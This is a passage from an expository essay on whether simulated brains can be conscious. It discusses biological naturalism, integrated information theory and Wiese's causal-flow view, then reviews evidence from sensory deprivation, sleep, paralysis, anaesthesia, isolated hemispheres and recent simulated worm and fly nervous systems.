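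It is also unclear what sort of self-maintenance Seth should require. A hospital patient can be wide awake while machines do the work of their heart and kidneys, so a person can be conscious without keeping their whole body going unaided. Seth can say that the patient's cells still maintain themselves. But then a living brain in a vat would also meet the requirement, however artificial the vat. So might a cerebral organoid, a small piece of brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory. Seth calls organoids an interesting test case because he can conceive of consciousness being biological without requiring a body or surroundings.

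Seth also mentions the idea that living things have "skin in the game". If an engineer built a computer that melts if the simulated person dies, the computer would have something at stake, but it is hard to believe that this change could produce experience. Seth could reply that the machine still does not produce its own parts. The argument would then depend on self-production rather than on having something at stake, and we would still need to know why a system that makes its own molecules should feel anything as a result.

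The answer has little to do with whether the surroundings are virtual. A robot in the real world may have to manage its energy and avoid damage, which Seth regards as a real, non-biological form of self-regulation, but he does not think that this would make it alive in the way that matters to him. A person in virtual reality is still alive. Seth also says a functionalist should accept that if computation is enough for consciousness, virtual bodies and virtual environments "should also be sufficient". He agrees with Finney on this point, though he does not believe that computation is enough.

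### Integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed integrated information theory in 2004. It holds, roughly, that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a single whole. The theory gives no special importance to living material, but it does require this integration to be physical and "not merely functional", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains.

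An example with three logic gates, adapted from *Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2014), shows what this means. Gate C comes on when exactly one of gates A and B was on a moment earlier. So if C is on, A and B must have been in different states, which rules out two of their four possible combinations. If we cut the wire from B and send C random signals instead, C's state gives no information about A either. C's state can therefore rule out combinations only when both wires are connected.

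The theory's measure, Φ (phi), is how much of this a system loses when cut at its weakest point. If the cut makes no difference, the system is only a collection of parts and Φ is zero. A complex is a set of parts with more Φ than any set that overlaps it, and only complexes are conscious.

This explains some puzzling facts about the brain. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose nearly all of it become clumsy and slur their speech without reporting any loss of experience. Tononi and Koch attribute this to the cerebellum being made of small modules that work largely independently, whereas specialised areas of the cortex interact constantly. They also describe experiments that sent a magnetic pulse into the cortex. In conscious people, the pulse set off a complicated pattern of activity across a wide area. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia,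 the response either stayed local or was simple and uniform.

The experiments are good evidence that integration matters in brains, but they cannot show that the integration has to be physical, because all the subjects had the same kind of hardware. A faithful brain simulation would respond to a simulated pulse with the same complicated pattern.

Tononi and Koch nevertheless hold that the simulation would experience next to nothing. They compare it to a simulated star, which does not bend space around the computer. A functionalist can answer, as with simulated rain, that experience may be something a simulation can reproduce, unlike gravity. But Tononi and Koch also argue that to find out whether the computer is conscious, one should ignore the program and examine how physical components such as transistors affect one another. Each component in a digital circuit connects directly to only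 a few others, so they suspected that the machine would break down into many tiny complexes with very little Φ, operating at the speed of the computer's clock.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked this out for systems small enough to analyse. They compared pairs of systems built from simple units that are either on or off. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory as ordinary computers do, and it simulated the other system completely. The two were functionally equivalent, but according to the theory they did not have the same experience, whatever function the simulated system performed. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could reproduce human behaviour, possibly even by simulating the brain's neurons, without reproducing human experience.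 Their calculation shows what the theory implies but does not test whether the theory is true.

### Which physical units count

Whether the theory counts the computer as conscious depends on what counts as one of its units. The computer could be described as many transistors or as fewer, larger blocks, each storing the state of one simulated neuron. The theory allows large units in principle, and has to, because a neuron is itself a large collection of molecules. Under Tononi and Koch's rule, the units are whichever ones give the highest Φ, and these exclude all others. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), which sets out the theory's current version, keeps this rule. If the rule is right, nobody can make a computer conscious by describing it as a set of neurons.

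A functionalist can question why only one set of units should count as real. A computer can carry out several computations at once, so perhaps the transistors and the simulated neurons are both real units. Kanai and Ma, for instance, leave open which level of organisation matters.

Tononi and Koch give two reasons for excluding all but one level. They say that including more would count the same causes twice. They also think it is self-evident that a person has a single experience, without a second one that lacks only, say, the colour. But introspection could not rule out a second experience, because if some of the same neurons also supported a colourless one, the person seeing the colours would not know about it, just as Searle might not know about a second mind that understood Chinese.

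Tononi and Koch accept that any network with feedback has a counterpart without feedback that gives the same outputs over a limited time, but on their theory the counterpart has no experience at all. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes another objection, the "unfolding argument", which critics base on such cases. They argue that if changing a system's mechanisms can make it unconscious without changing any of its outward responses, those mechanisms cannot be necessary to explain the data about consciousness. Tononi and Koch think behaviour is a good first guide to consciousness in evolved creatures, but not in machines with a very different design. Their position is consistent, but it means no conversation with a simulated person could count against their verdict on whether that person is conscious.

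Tononi and Koch also accept consequences that some philosophers have treated as absurd. They hold that a silent neuron contributes to experience as long as it could have fired. If a drug disabled the neuron, it would stop contributing, even though it was already silent. Maudlin refused to believe that a toothache could depend on machinery that never moves. Tononi and Koch also predict the kind of sudden change that Chalmers thought too strange to accept. If the connections between the two halves of a brain gradually weakened, one mind would suddenly become two.

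In Tononi and Koch's account, surroundings play no direct part in whether a system is conscious. The retina and the nerve cells that drive the muscles can affect the main complex while remaining outside it. A thought about the actress Jennifer Aniston is just as meaningful in a dream as while watching a film, because its meaning comes from its relations to the rest of the complex. A living brain would therefore stay conscious in a virtual world if that world kept it in a suitable state. Connecting a computer to a robot would not make the simulated brain conscious, because adding cameras does not change the processor's wiring. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) notes that Tononi and Koch's verdict on a digital computer is the same whatever program it runs.

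### The processor in the middle

Seth also mentions the philosopher Wanja Wiese's view that consciousness requires a match between a system's computations and its physical activity. Like Seth, Wiese uses the free energy principle, but Wiese assumes less. The view starts from the premise that certain computations are enough for consciousness in living things. Whether they are enough in a machine may depend on how the machine carries them out.

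Wiese looks for differences between an organism and a computer that simulates it. An organism uses less energy for its computations, but it is hard to see why using less energy should be necessary for experience. An organism also stays in existence partly by carrying out its computations, whereas the computer's existence does not depend on how well the simulated creature does. Wiese finds this second difference more interesting, but thinks that requiring it for consciousness is too strong without further argument. If it were required, each of us could conclude, just from being conscious, that we are not living in a simulation.

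The remaining difference is the path from cause to effect. In an animal, things in the world act on the sense organs, which act on the brain, which acts on the muscles, which act on the world. Each link affects the next directly. Most computers have a von Neumann architecture, in which the memory is separate from the processor. To let a virtual apple affect a virtual eye, the processor fetches the apple's data from memory, calculates the effect and writes new data for the eye. The apple's data never act directly on the eye's data, and the data for one simulated neuron never act directly on the data for its neighbour.

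Wiese explains that this might matter because a conventional computer contains no piece of hardware that someone could remove and install in a robot as the simulated brain. Someone could copy the program into the robot, but the simulated person would leave their old hardware behind. By contrast, a surgeon could in principle take a brain out of a vat and put it back into a body, and an engineer could move a brain made of silicon chips into a robot. Block called a brain in a vat a limiting case of an amputee. A living person who enters a virtual world also keeps the same brain.

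Wiese admits having no decisive argument that this difference matters. One reason to doubt that it does is that most neurons do not touch one another either; they communicate by releasing chemicals into a gap. But each gap serves one connection, while the processor serves every connection in turn. Dennett's flat brain, in which signals wait for one another at crossings, falls between these two cases. If experience survives when a few signals share a crossing, Wiese's supporters need to explain why it would disappear when all signals share a processor.

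A brain simulation on a conventional computer would fail Wiese's condition in a robot as well as in a virtual world, because adding a camera would not remove the processor as an intermediary.

### Brain-like chips in a virtual world

Different hardware would change some of these verdicts. Suppose engineers give every neuron of a scanned brain its own circuit, connect the circuits as the neurons were connected, and use an ordinary computer to supply a virtual body and world, with no input from outside. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), integrated information theory implies that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. This brain would also meet Wiese's condition if its circuits acted on one another directly, since an engineer could detach it from the computer and put it in a robot. The parts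 of the computer running the virtual world would still interact through a processor, but this wouldn't matter, because the world doesn't need to be conscious.

| Theory | Simulation on a conventional computer, in a robot | Living person in a virtual world | Brain-like chips in a virtual world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactive view | Not conscious, because the robot does not sustain itself | Conscious | Not conscious without a self-sustaining body |
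| Seth's biological naturalism | Not conscious, because it is not alive | Conscious | Not conscious unless the hardware is in some sense alive |
| Integrated information theory | Next to no experience | Conscious | Conscious if the chips' causal structure is close enough to a brain's |
| Wiese's causal-flow condition | Fails the condition | Meets the condition | Can meet the condition, which may not be sufficient |

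No theory in this table supports a functionalist who thinks the robot is conscious but the sealed simulation is not. The theories differ most over the chips, where they disagree about whether consciousness requires life or a particular kind of wiring. On integrated information theory, for example, if engineers moved a simulated person with a headache from the chips to a conventional computer, the headache would almost vanish, but the person would keep complaining about it. Chalmers would find this extremely implausible, for the same reason he rejects dancing qualia. The environment does not explain the change, since the person could be in the same virtual room before and after the transfer, and putting them in a real room would not bring the headache back.

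## What happens to consciousness when a human brain is cut off from the world

Finney thought it obvious that a person in a sensory deprivation booth would stay conscious. Psychologists at McGill University in Montreal had tried a similar setup in the 1950s, and sleep researchers, anaesthetists and surgeons have since studied brains that are cut off more thoroughly. In every case so far, either the brain kept some contact with its body or surroundings, or no one could report what the isolation was like.

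### Days in a cubicle

*Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955) describes an experiment in which 13 male students earned twenty dollars a day for lying in a small cubicle at McGill. A translucent mask let in light but no shapes. Cotton gloves and cardboard cuffs that reached past the fingertips limited touch, and the hum of fans and an air conditioner covered outside noise. The students stayed two to five days and could talk to the experimenters through a microphone.

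Their reports show clearly that they were conscious. Nine of the 13 had visual hallucinations, which usually began as spots or lines and sometimes developed into patterns like wallpaper, then objects such as animals and ships, then whole scenes. The first hallucination came after about 31 hours on average, though one student reported something after half an hour and another only after 55 hours. The students had little control over what they saw. One tried to see a bottle of beer at the experimenter's suggestion and saw an empty bottle upside down. Doane also reviewed the results of 29 people from earlier McGill experiments and counted 18 who had clearly hallucinated. Four were confident they had not, and seven could not say whether they had been awake or when the experience had happened.

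These hallucinations are not good evidence of what a brain does without any input, because the light coming through the mask seems to have helped sustain them. When Doane put five students with persistent hallucinations in complete darkness, the images grew more vivid for a few minutes, then disappeared within two hours in three of them and greatly weakened in the other two. The hallucinations also didn't require general isolation. Four more people wore the mask but could walk about, talk and listen to the radio. Two of them hallucinated, one of whom first did so on a walk outdoors.

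Doane also recorded the students' brain activity by electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical signals from the scalp. The normal resting rhythm gradually slowed, and waves of two or three cycles per second became more common. A startling stimulus briefly reversed the trend. Reduced input can therefore slow the brain's electrical activity while the person remains conscious.

The students were still far from being brains in vats. They ate three meals a day sitting on the edge of the bed, smoked a cigarette after each one, and felt the mattress, their hunger and their own movements. The effects of low input are also hard to separate from those of boredom or loneliness. Myers, Murphy and Smith, in *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, kept people in a dark, quiet cubicle for four days and concluded that the effects seemed to depend on many conditions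 besides isolation.

Flotation tanks reduce outside input further, but sessions usually last about an hour. The person floats in the dark and quiet, in very salty water at skin temperature. Hruby, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Induction of altered states of consciousness during Floatation-REST*, had 50 healthy people spend 60 minutes in a tank and 60 minutes on a warm waterbed, in random order. Floating distorted people's sense of time and made the edges of their bodies feel less distinct. However, *Taking the body off the mind*, a brain-imaging study of flotation, rejects the name "sensory deprivation" because people in the tank become more aware of their breathing and heartbeat. So the tank removes much of the outside world but leaves the inside of the body, which matters most on the enactive view.

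These experiments suggest that a living brain on sparse input would stay conscious, at least for some days, as long as it still received signals from a body. A simulated brain would need similar signals for the comparison to hold, but a heartbeat and the pressure of a mattress are much easier to compute than a city street. The results also make it harder to say how much physical input a mind needs. Someone who accepts that formless light, a hum and a mattress are enough for a student in a cubicle would have to explain why a detailed virtual city, with things to do in it, is not enough for a simulated brain.

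### Waking sleepers up

During dreams, the brain mostly cuts itself off from the world. Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) explain in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* that changes in brain chemistry stop most sensory signals from reaching the cortex and inhibit the neurons that drive the muscles. A person asleep in a quiet bedroom can still experience a crowded street.

Researchers estimate how often sleepers have experiences by waking them repeatedly during the night and asking what was going through their minds. People often report dreams even from non-REM sleep, which lacks the rapid eye movements that scientists once thought marked dreaming. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) summarises several of these studies. In one, people woken from non-REM sleep described a dream 45 per cent of the time, had a vague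 sense of having dreamed 33 per cent of the time and reported no experience 22 per cent of the time. In another, the figures were 34, 39 and 28 per cent. In a large survey, people woken from the deepest stage of non-REM sleep reported no experience around 70 per cent of the time.

People give these reports after waking, so a sceptic could suggest that they invent the dream as they wake. One way to answer this would be to find brain activity before the awakening that predicts what the sleeper will say. A 2017 paper by Francesca Siclari and her colleagues reported such activity, but the finding is disputed. *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, a commentary on that paper, cites a later study by Wong and colleagues, which used the same method with blinded analyses and found no significant difference between awakenings with and without dream recall. *We are the Sensors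 of Consciousness!*, a review of awakening studies, notes that several studies point to an area at the back of the cortex but that researchers have not reached a consensus.

Sleepwalking gives some further support. Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, interviewed people straight after sleepwalking and similar episodes. People described an experience in 56 per cent of cases, reported none in 19 per cent, and could not recall the content in the remaining 25 per cent. Before reports of experience, the front of the cortex produced large slow waves while the back became more active, much as Siclari had described for dreams. This earlier difference in brain activity would be surprising if people had made up the experiences afterwards, but the dispute over dreams is a reason to wait for more studies.

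Few researchers doubt that dreams are experiences, though they disagree about which brain activity goes with them. Dreams therefore show that a person can have rich experience of a scene that isn't in their surroundings at the time. They don't show that a brain needs no connections, because a sleeping brain still has them. It still receives signals from the ears, so a loud noise will wake the sleeper, and it still regulates breathing and temperature. It has also spent years learning what the world looks like.

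If functionalists are right that consciousness depends on how a brain is organised, a simulated brain that reproduced all the changes of sleep could dream too, even if the simulation included a body but hardly any world around it. A simulated brain that is awake in a sealed virtual environment interacts more than a dreaming one, because its surroundings respond to what it does.

### Unable to move

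Curare, a plant poison, blocks the signals from nerves to muscles. On 10 January 1946 an anaesthetist, Scott Smith, let his colleagues paralyse him with a purified form of it while he was awake. According to The Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, his colleagues were ready to put a breathing tube into his windpipe, and an EEG confirmed that he was awake. They published the experiment in 1947, with his minute-by-minute account, as "The lack of cerebral effects of d-tubocurarine".

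Smith was paralysed but could still hear and feel, so his brain lost most of its output but kept its input. When his brain sent a command to lift a hand, the hand did not move, and nothing he saw or felt changed in response. In this respect he was like the person who receives a recording of an apple that does not move when they look away. His experience is strong evidence that consciousness does not depend from minute to minute on the ability to act on one's surroundings. However, he was paralysed only briefly, and his brain could still influence his heart.

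Some people live in this condition for much longer. In locked-in syndrome, damage to the brainstem cuts the nerve fibres that control movement but usually spares those for blinking and moving the eyes up and down. Many patients use these movements to hold conversations, so nobody doubts that they are conscious. A few lose even the eye movements. Bayne and colleagues see every reason to think that these patients remain conscious too, since losing control of one more set of muscles is unlikely to end experience. They infer this from the patients who can answer, without reports from the fully locked-in patients themselves.

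Brain recordings can sometimes provide evidence of consciousness when movements do not. Roughly 15 per cent of patients who show no behavioural signs of consciousness after a coma can change their brain activity when someone asks them to. But this test works only for people who can hear and understand the request, so it cannot detect consciousness in people who have also lost sensory input.

Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which inflammation damages the nerves outside the brain, comes closer to removing both. The paralysis can be so complete that doctors mistake it for brain death, and many, but not all, sensory nerves also fail. The few EEGs from such patients show either normal waking activity or mild slowing. Many patients have vivid dreams and intense hallucinations in the early stages. Those who recover are often confused and remember little, but some recall being vividly conscious,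 in an altered state, while completely paralysed. Bayne and colleagues also cite one conscious patient who temporarily lost sight, hearing, touch and all movement through a combination of illnesses.

Even these patients' brains were in living bodies that supplied them with blood, and they may have received some signals from the internal organs. The cases are rare, and most of the evidence depends on memories from an illness that disturbs memory. Still, the cases count against any theory that consciousness requires a constant exchange of signals with the surroundings. A defender of the real-world requirement could accept this and say that a past connection to the world, or the ability to be reconnected, is enough. A scanned brain in a sealed simulation could meet both conditions, because the original brain had a physical past and engineers could connect the copy to a robot.

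### Dreaming under anaesthesia

People who are unresponsive under anaesthesia may have no experience, or they may be having one unrelated to what is happening around them. Researchers call the second state disconnected consciousness, as opposed to the connected consciousness of someone who can hear the surgeon talking.

*Dreaming during anaesthesia*, a review, found only seven studies of the neural basis of dreaming or disconnected consciousness under anaesthetics, six of them experimental. In one, Casey and colleagues repeatedly woke people from sedation and asked what they had been experiencing. They analysed the last 20 seconds of 256-electrode EEG before each awakening. They developed their EEG markers with one drug, dexmedetomidine, and tested them with another, propofol, and with natural sleep. With both drugs, people who had been having dreamlike experiences showed more slow activity,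 between 0.5 and 4 cycles per second, than people who had been aware of their surroundings. So some slow activity may indicate that the brain has stopped processing outside signals, not that experience has stopped.

Ketamine gives the clearest example of experience without input. According to Bayne and colleagues, some doses block signals from both inside and outside the body, which makes surgery possible. Yet people under ketamine can have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences, which they describe once the drug wears off. Unlike people in a flotation tank, they are not paying closer attention to their heartbeat.

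The patient's brain is still regulating a body, and ketamine may not block every signal. The drug also changes how the cortex works, so its effects cannot show what an undrugged brain would experience without input. They do show that a patient can have an experience that includes neither the surgeon's knife nor their own organs. This weakens the suggestion that a simulated brain would need signals from real skin and organs to have experiences. An enactivist could reply that the patient on ketamine is still alive, and that consciousness depends on staying alive.

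The same reports help researchers check the magnetic-pulse test that Tononi and Koch describe. The test measures the complexity of the brain's response, called the perturbational complexity index. The index is high in people who were unresponsive at the time but later report dreams or ketamine experiences, which makes it more useful than a test that requires someone to answer or follow a command. However, the evidence for it still comes from people who eventually woke up and gave a report, and the index may not apply to brain tissue that is organised very differently.

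### Half a brain on its own

Dreamers and ketamine patients can reconnect with the world. Bayne, Seth and Massimini asked whether brain tissue that can never reconnect could also have experiences. They call this an "island of awareness", a stream of consciousness that receives nothing from the senses and cannot be expressed through movement.

One possible example of a brain cut off from the world is a hemisphere disconnected by surgery for severe childhood epilepsy. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons cut the connections between a damaged hemisphere and the rest of the brain, including the brainstem and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain through which most sensory signals pass. They leave the hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply intact. The child recovers and lives with the other hemisphere, which shows that one hemisphere with its normal connections is enough for consciousness. The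 child cannot tell us whether the disconnected hemisphere also supports experience.

A whole brain outside the skull would be a closer match for the philosophers' brain in a vat. Bayne and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers removed pigs' brains up to four hours after death and restored their circulation and some cell functions. The researchers saw spontaneous activity at synapses but no coordinated activity across the brain. But they had used a solution that suppresses neural activity, so the experiment could not show whether such a brain would wake up.

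Researchers first examined isolated human hemispheres with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) reports that the isolated hemispheres of two young patients still contained organised networks. A computer classifier classed the pattern as most like that of patients in a minimally conscious state.

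Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 patients and compared them with 24 healthy people. They focused on the default-mode network, a set of regions that becomes more active when people daydream or remember. Only eight of the isolated hemispheres had enough undamaged tissue to analyse. In those eight, activity across the network still rose and fell together much as it does in healthy brains, but its usual tendency to fall when activity in other regions rises was weaker. Bauer and colleagues regard the network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

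The network may not even be necessary for consciousness. Colombo and colleagues point out that psychedelic drugs can disrupt it while people have vivid experiences, and that it can persist in coma, under general anaesthesia and in deep sleep, though Bauer and colleagues cite other studies in which anaesthetics did break it down. A preserved network therefore shows that the isolated hemisphere has not fallen into random activity, but it is little evidence either way about whether the hemisphere is conscious.

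### Slow waves in the isolated cortex

Colombo and colleagues did the first EEG study of isolated cortex in awake patients, recording ten children before and after surgery. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region towards the back of one hemisphere in the other three. The second recording was made on average about 20 months after the operation, while the child lay awake. A neurologist removed any sections of the recordings that showed signs of epilepsy.

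The main measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the power of brain waves falls as their frequency rises. If P(f) is the power at frequency f, then roughly

log P(f) = a + b log f,

where a is a constant and b is the exponent. A more negative b means that slow waves account for more of the activity. If b is −2, for example, doubling the frequency divides the power by four, but if b is −3, it divides it by eight. Earlier studies had found that the exponent tracks consciousness in sleep and anaesthesia, and they had also tested it on ketamine dreams and locked-in patients, whose outward stillness could mislead a simpler test.

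After surgery, the exponent became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. Colombo and colleagues compared the results with those of 44 healthy children who had fallen asleep during a recording. Non-REM sleep ranges from stage N1, the lightest, to N3, the deepest.

| | Cortex that surgeons disconnected | Matching cortex on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | Similar to N1 sleep | Closest to wakefulness |
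| After surgery | Between N2 and N3 sleep | Closest to wakefulness |

While the child was awake, half of the brain produced activity like that of deep sleep. In the longest case, this was still true nearly three years after surgery. The activity differed somewhat from normal sleep, because the waves were smaller and slower and lacked the short bursts called spindles, which depend on the thalamus. In Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?*, Seth, who worked on the study, objects to calling the state sleep because of these differences.

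Slow waves might prevent experience because they reflect moments when many neurons fall silent together. These silences interrupt the back-and-forth activity that is necessary for consciousness according to several theories. The waves in the isolated cortex also resemble a type of slow wave in deep sleep that predicts people will report having had no experience when they wake. Colombo and colleagues conclude that the recordings are consistent with absent or reduced awareness.

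Massimini told Scientific American that using slow waves as a sign of unconsciousness is "not watertight." People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, can be conscious while their EEG shows strong slow waves, and so can some people under sedation or on psychedelic drugs. Electrodes on the scalp could also miss a small area of more wakeful activity underneath. A magnetic pulse would be a better test, but it might set off seizures in tissue that surgeons disconnected because it was prone to them.

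### Missing signals or a missing world

Even if the isolated hemisphere is unconscious, that wouldn't show that consciousness requires contact with the world. Surgeons also cut the hemisphere off from the brainstem, which keeps the cortex awake, and the loss of those waking signals could explain the unconsciousness. A person who loses sight, hearing and touch can still receive these signals.

The surgery also cuts the other hemisphere's links with its partner, but that hemisphere keeps its connections to the brainstem and thalamus, and in these children it showed no significant slowing. Colombo and colleagues infer that the slow waves come mainly from losing input from deeper structures. That input includes both sensory signals and signals that keep the cortex awake, so comparing the hemispheres doesn't fully separate the effects of losing each. The Guillain-Barré patients had lost all movement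 and much of their sensation, but their brainstems still worked, and their waking EEGs were normal or only slightly slow. Together, these cases suggest that the disconnected hemisphere is in a sleeplike state more because it has lost the waking signals than because it is cut off from the world.

Bayne and colleagues consider whether the waking signals could come from somewhere else. If the brainstem only helps to cause the right state in the cortex, electrical or chemical stimulation might produce that state instead, and an isolated hemisphere might become conscious. If activity in the brainstem or thalamus is itself part of an experience, the hemisphere alone could not be conscious, but a complete isolated brain still could be. Neither possibility would require a physical or virtual environment.

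A simulation of only the cortex could produce slow waves because it lacked waking signals from the brainstem and thalamus, not because its world was virtual. Engineers could fix this by simulating those regions or supplying their signals. They could then turn off the virtual world and leave the waking signals running, which nobody can do as cleanly in a patient. If the simulated brain stayed in a wakeful pattern, that pattern would not depend on having a world. Engineers would still need a theory, such as functionalism, to infer experience from the pattern.

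Convincing signs of consciousness in an isolated hemisphere would be strong evidence against theories on which consciousness extends into the body and its surroundings. Researchers have not found such signs, but this is much weaker evidence for those theories, because the hemisphere is abnormal in many other ways. It was damaged before the operation, and its activity was already slower than normal. It may also not be completely isolated, since the nerves for smell still reach it in some patients.

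### Before any contact with a world

The adults in these studies had all spent years among physical things, so the studies cannot show whether a brain needs such a past to be conscious. Lorrey made this point in 1998 when he compared the womb to a sensory deprivation chamber. The comparison is poor because a fetus moves, touches itself and the wall of the womb, and can hear by late pregnancy. It has less contact with the world than a baby but more than an isolated hemisphere.

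Bayne and colleagues mention that an island of awareness might also occur in the womb. They cite a 2009 review by the paediatrician Hugo Lagercrantz and the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux, who argued that a fetus is asleep nearly all the time, partly because conditions in the womb sedate it. They argued that a newborn, by contrast, can be awake and aware through its senses. On this view, Lorrey was roughly right about the fetus but put the start of awareness too late. Some other researchers think consciousness begins before birth, and others think it begins only many months after, when a child has developed more complex thinking.

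Even a firm date for the start of consciousness would not settle whether past interaction with the world is necessary. At birth a baby's oxygen supply, hormones and surroundings all change at once, while its brain continues to mature. A better comparison would be between a premature baby and a fetus of the same age, since their brains are about equally mature but their surroundings differ. However, neither can report an experience, and the womb sedates the fetus. If only the premature baby showed signs of consciousness, the reason could be that it was awake, rather than that it had interacted with the world.

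There is better evidence that past interaction affects what a person experiences. Doane's students saw ships and printed words, which they must have learned about before entering the cubicle. Doane also cites a study of 24 children who had lost limbs. None of those who lost a limb before the age of six felt a phantom limb afterwards. Doane says the result is far from conclusive, but it would make sense if the brain needs time to build up a picture of the body before it can feel a missing part. Neither example shows that a brain without this learning would feel nothing.

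One of Bauer and colleagues' patients comes closer to a test because surgeons disconnected her right hemisphere before her first birthday. It was one of the eight isolated hemispheres the team analysed. She was 16 by then, so it had spent about 15 years without contact with the world after less than one year with it. Bauer and colleagues report results only for the group, so we cannot tell whether her hemisphere had a normal default-mode network. If it did, that would suggest that the network can last, and perhaps develop, with very little experience of the world, but it would not show that the hemisphere was conscious.

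A cerebral organoid has no such past. Some organoids produce electrical waves that resemble the EEG of premature babies in some ways, but they lack much of a brain's structure, including blood vessels. Bayne and colleagues leave open whether an organoid could be conscious. If one turned out not to be, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was its lack of a past or its incomplete anatomy.

A brain simulation could separate the effects of anatomy from the effects of having a world to interact with. Researchers could make copies of a simulated newborn brain, all with the same starting anatomy, and raise them in different virtual worlds or leave one with no world. If only the copies with a world developed waking patterns like a child's, that would be evidence that a brain needs something to interact with as it grows. To learn whether that world has to be physical, researchers would have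 to raise another copy in a robot and give a virtual twin the same signals and responses. If the program is deterministic, both copies would go through exactly the same states, so no measurement of the simulated brains could favour the physical upbringing over the virtual one.

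## Simulated nervous systems and living neurons in virtual worlds

Nobody can yet raise a simulated infant in a virtual world, but researchers have given simulated worm and fly nervous systems virtual bodies, and a company in Melbourne has connected living neurons to a video game.

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* was an obvious place to start because it has only 302 neurons and biologists had mapped their connections by the 1980s. *OpenWorm*, a 2018 overview by the developers of an open-source simulated worm, describes joining a model of the worm's neurons to a model of its body moving through fluid or gel. In *Dynamic Worm*, Shlizerman and Kim (2019) simulated 279 neurons, the muscle forces they produce and the resulting postures. Outside forces on the body also changed the neural activity, and injecting current into chosen neurons produced movements typical of the living worm. The review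 *From small brains to smart machines* describes a more recent model that adds the shapes of the neurons, muscle fibres in a soft body, and surroundings like those that drive a real worm's behaviour.

### From a map to a running brain

A fruit fly's brain is several hundred times larger than a worm's. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used a map of its connections, or connectome, to build a computer model with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* reports that when the model's sugar-sensing neurons were activated, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste.

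In this very simple model, each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that Shiu's team gave every neuron the same properties. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error.

The map shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, and modellers have to add the rest. According to the review *Connectomes*, they infer whether a connection excites or inhibits from its predicted chemical transmitter, and errors in the prediction carry over into the simulation. They also have to assume how a connection's strength depends on its synapse count. Hormones, learning and most changes of internal state are missing, so the model does not represent the difference between a hungry fly and a full one.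 It falls well short of what Sandberg and Bostrom call an emulation.

### Trained legs

Shiu's model had no body. The most lifelike virtual flies of the time had bodies, but their controllers did not come from a brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies using an artificial neural network trained to mimic the recorded movements of real flies. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave their controller the layout of the fly connectome but still trained it by deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to increase the reward it receives.

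In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and ate. Its chief executive wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The team connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated body with 87 joints. Virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. A program then reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, and passes the commands to controllers trained to imitate real flies. The body moves for 15 milliseconds and the cycle repeats. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. The visual activity in the video has little influence on the fly's behaviour.

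The critique *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon left out the roughly 15,000 neurons of the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord, which turn a command to walk into steps. Because the body's controllers can already produce walking and grooming, the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the connectome: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk. Shiu, now head of engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

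The sphinx in that headline is a fly's body with a worm's brain. Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington built it as a warning. They used deep reinforcement learning to train a network that translates the activity of a simulated worm's motor neurons into movements of a fly's legs, and the fly walked. Because a trained interface can produce fly-like walking from a worm's nervous system, walking is poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly's.

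The same problem affects the game-playing flies that hobbyists posted online in September 2026. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* reports that one software engineer set out to train a fly connectome on the shooting game *Doom*. Each frame stimulated sensory neurons, and damage in the game triggered two dopamine cells. In another demonstration, a fly seems to play the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, but the developer told followers that the fly had overtrained on one track and made little use of visual input.

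### Two nervous systems without a trained interface

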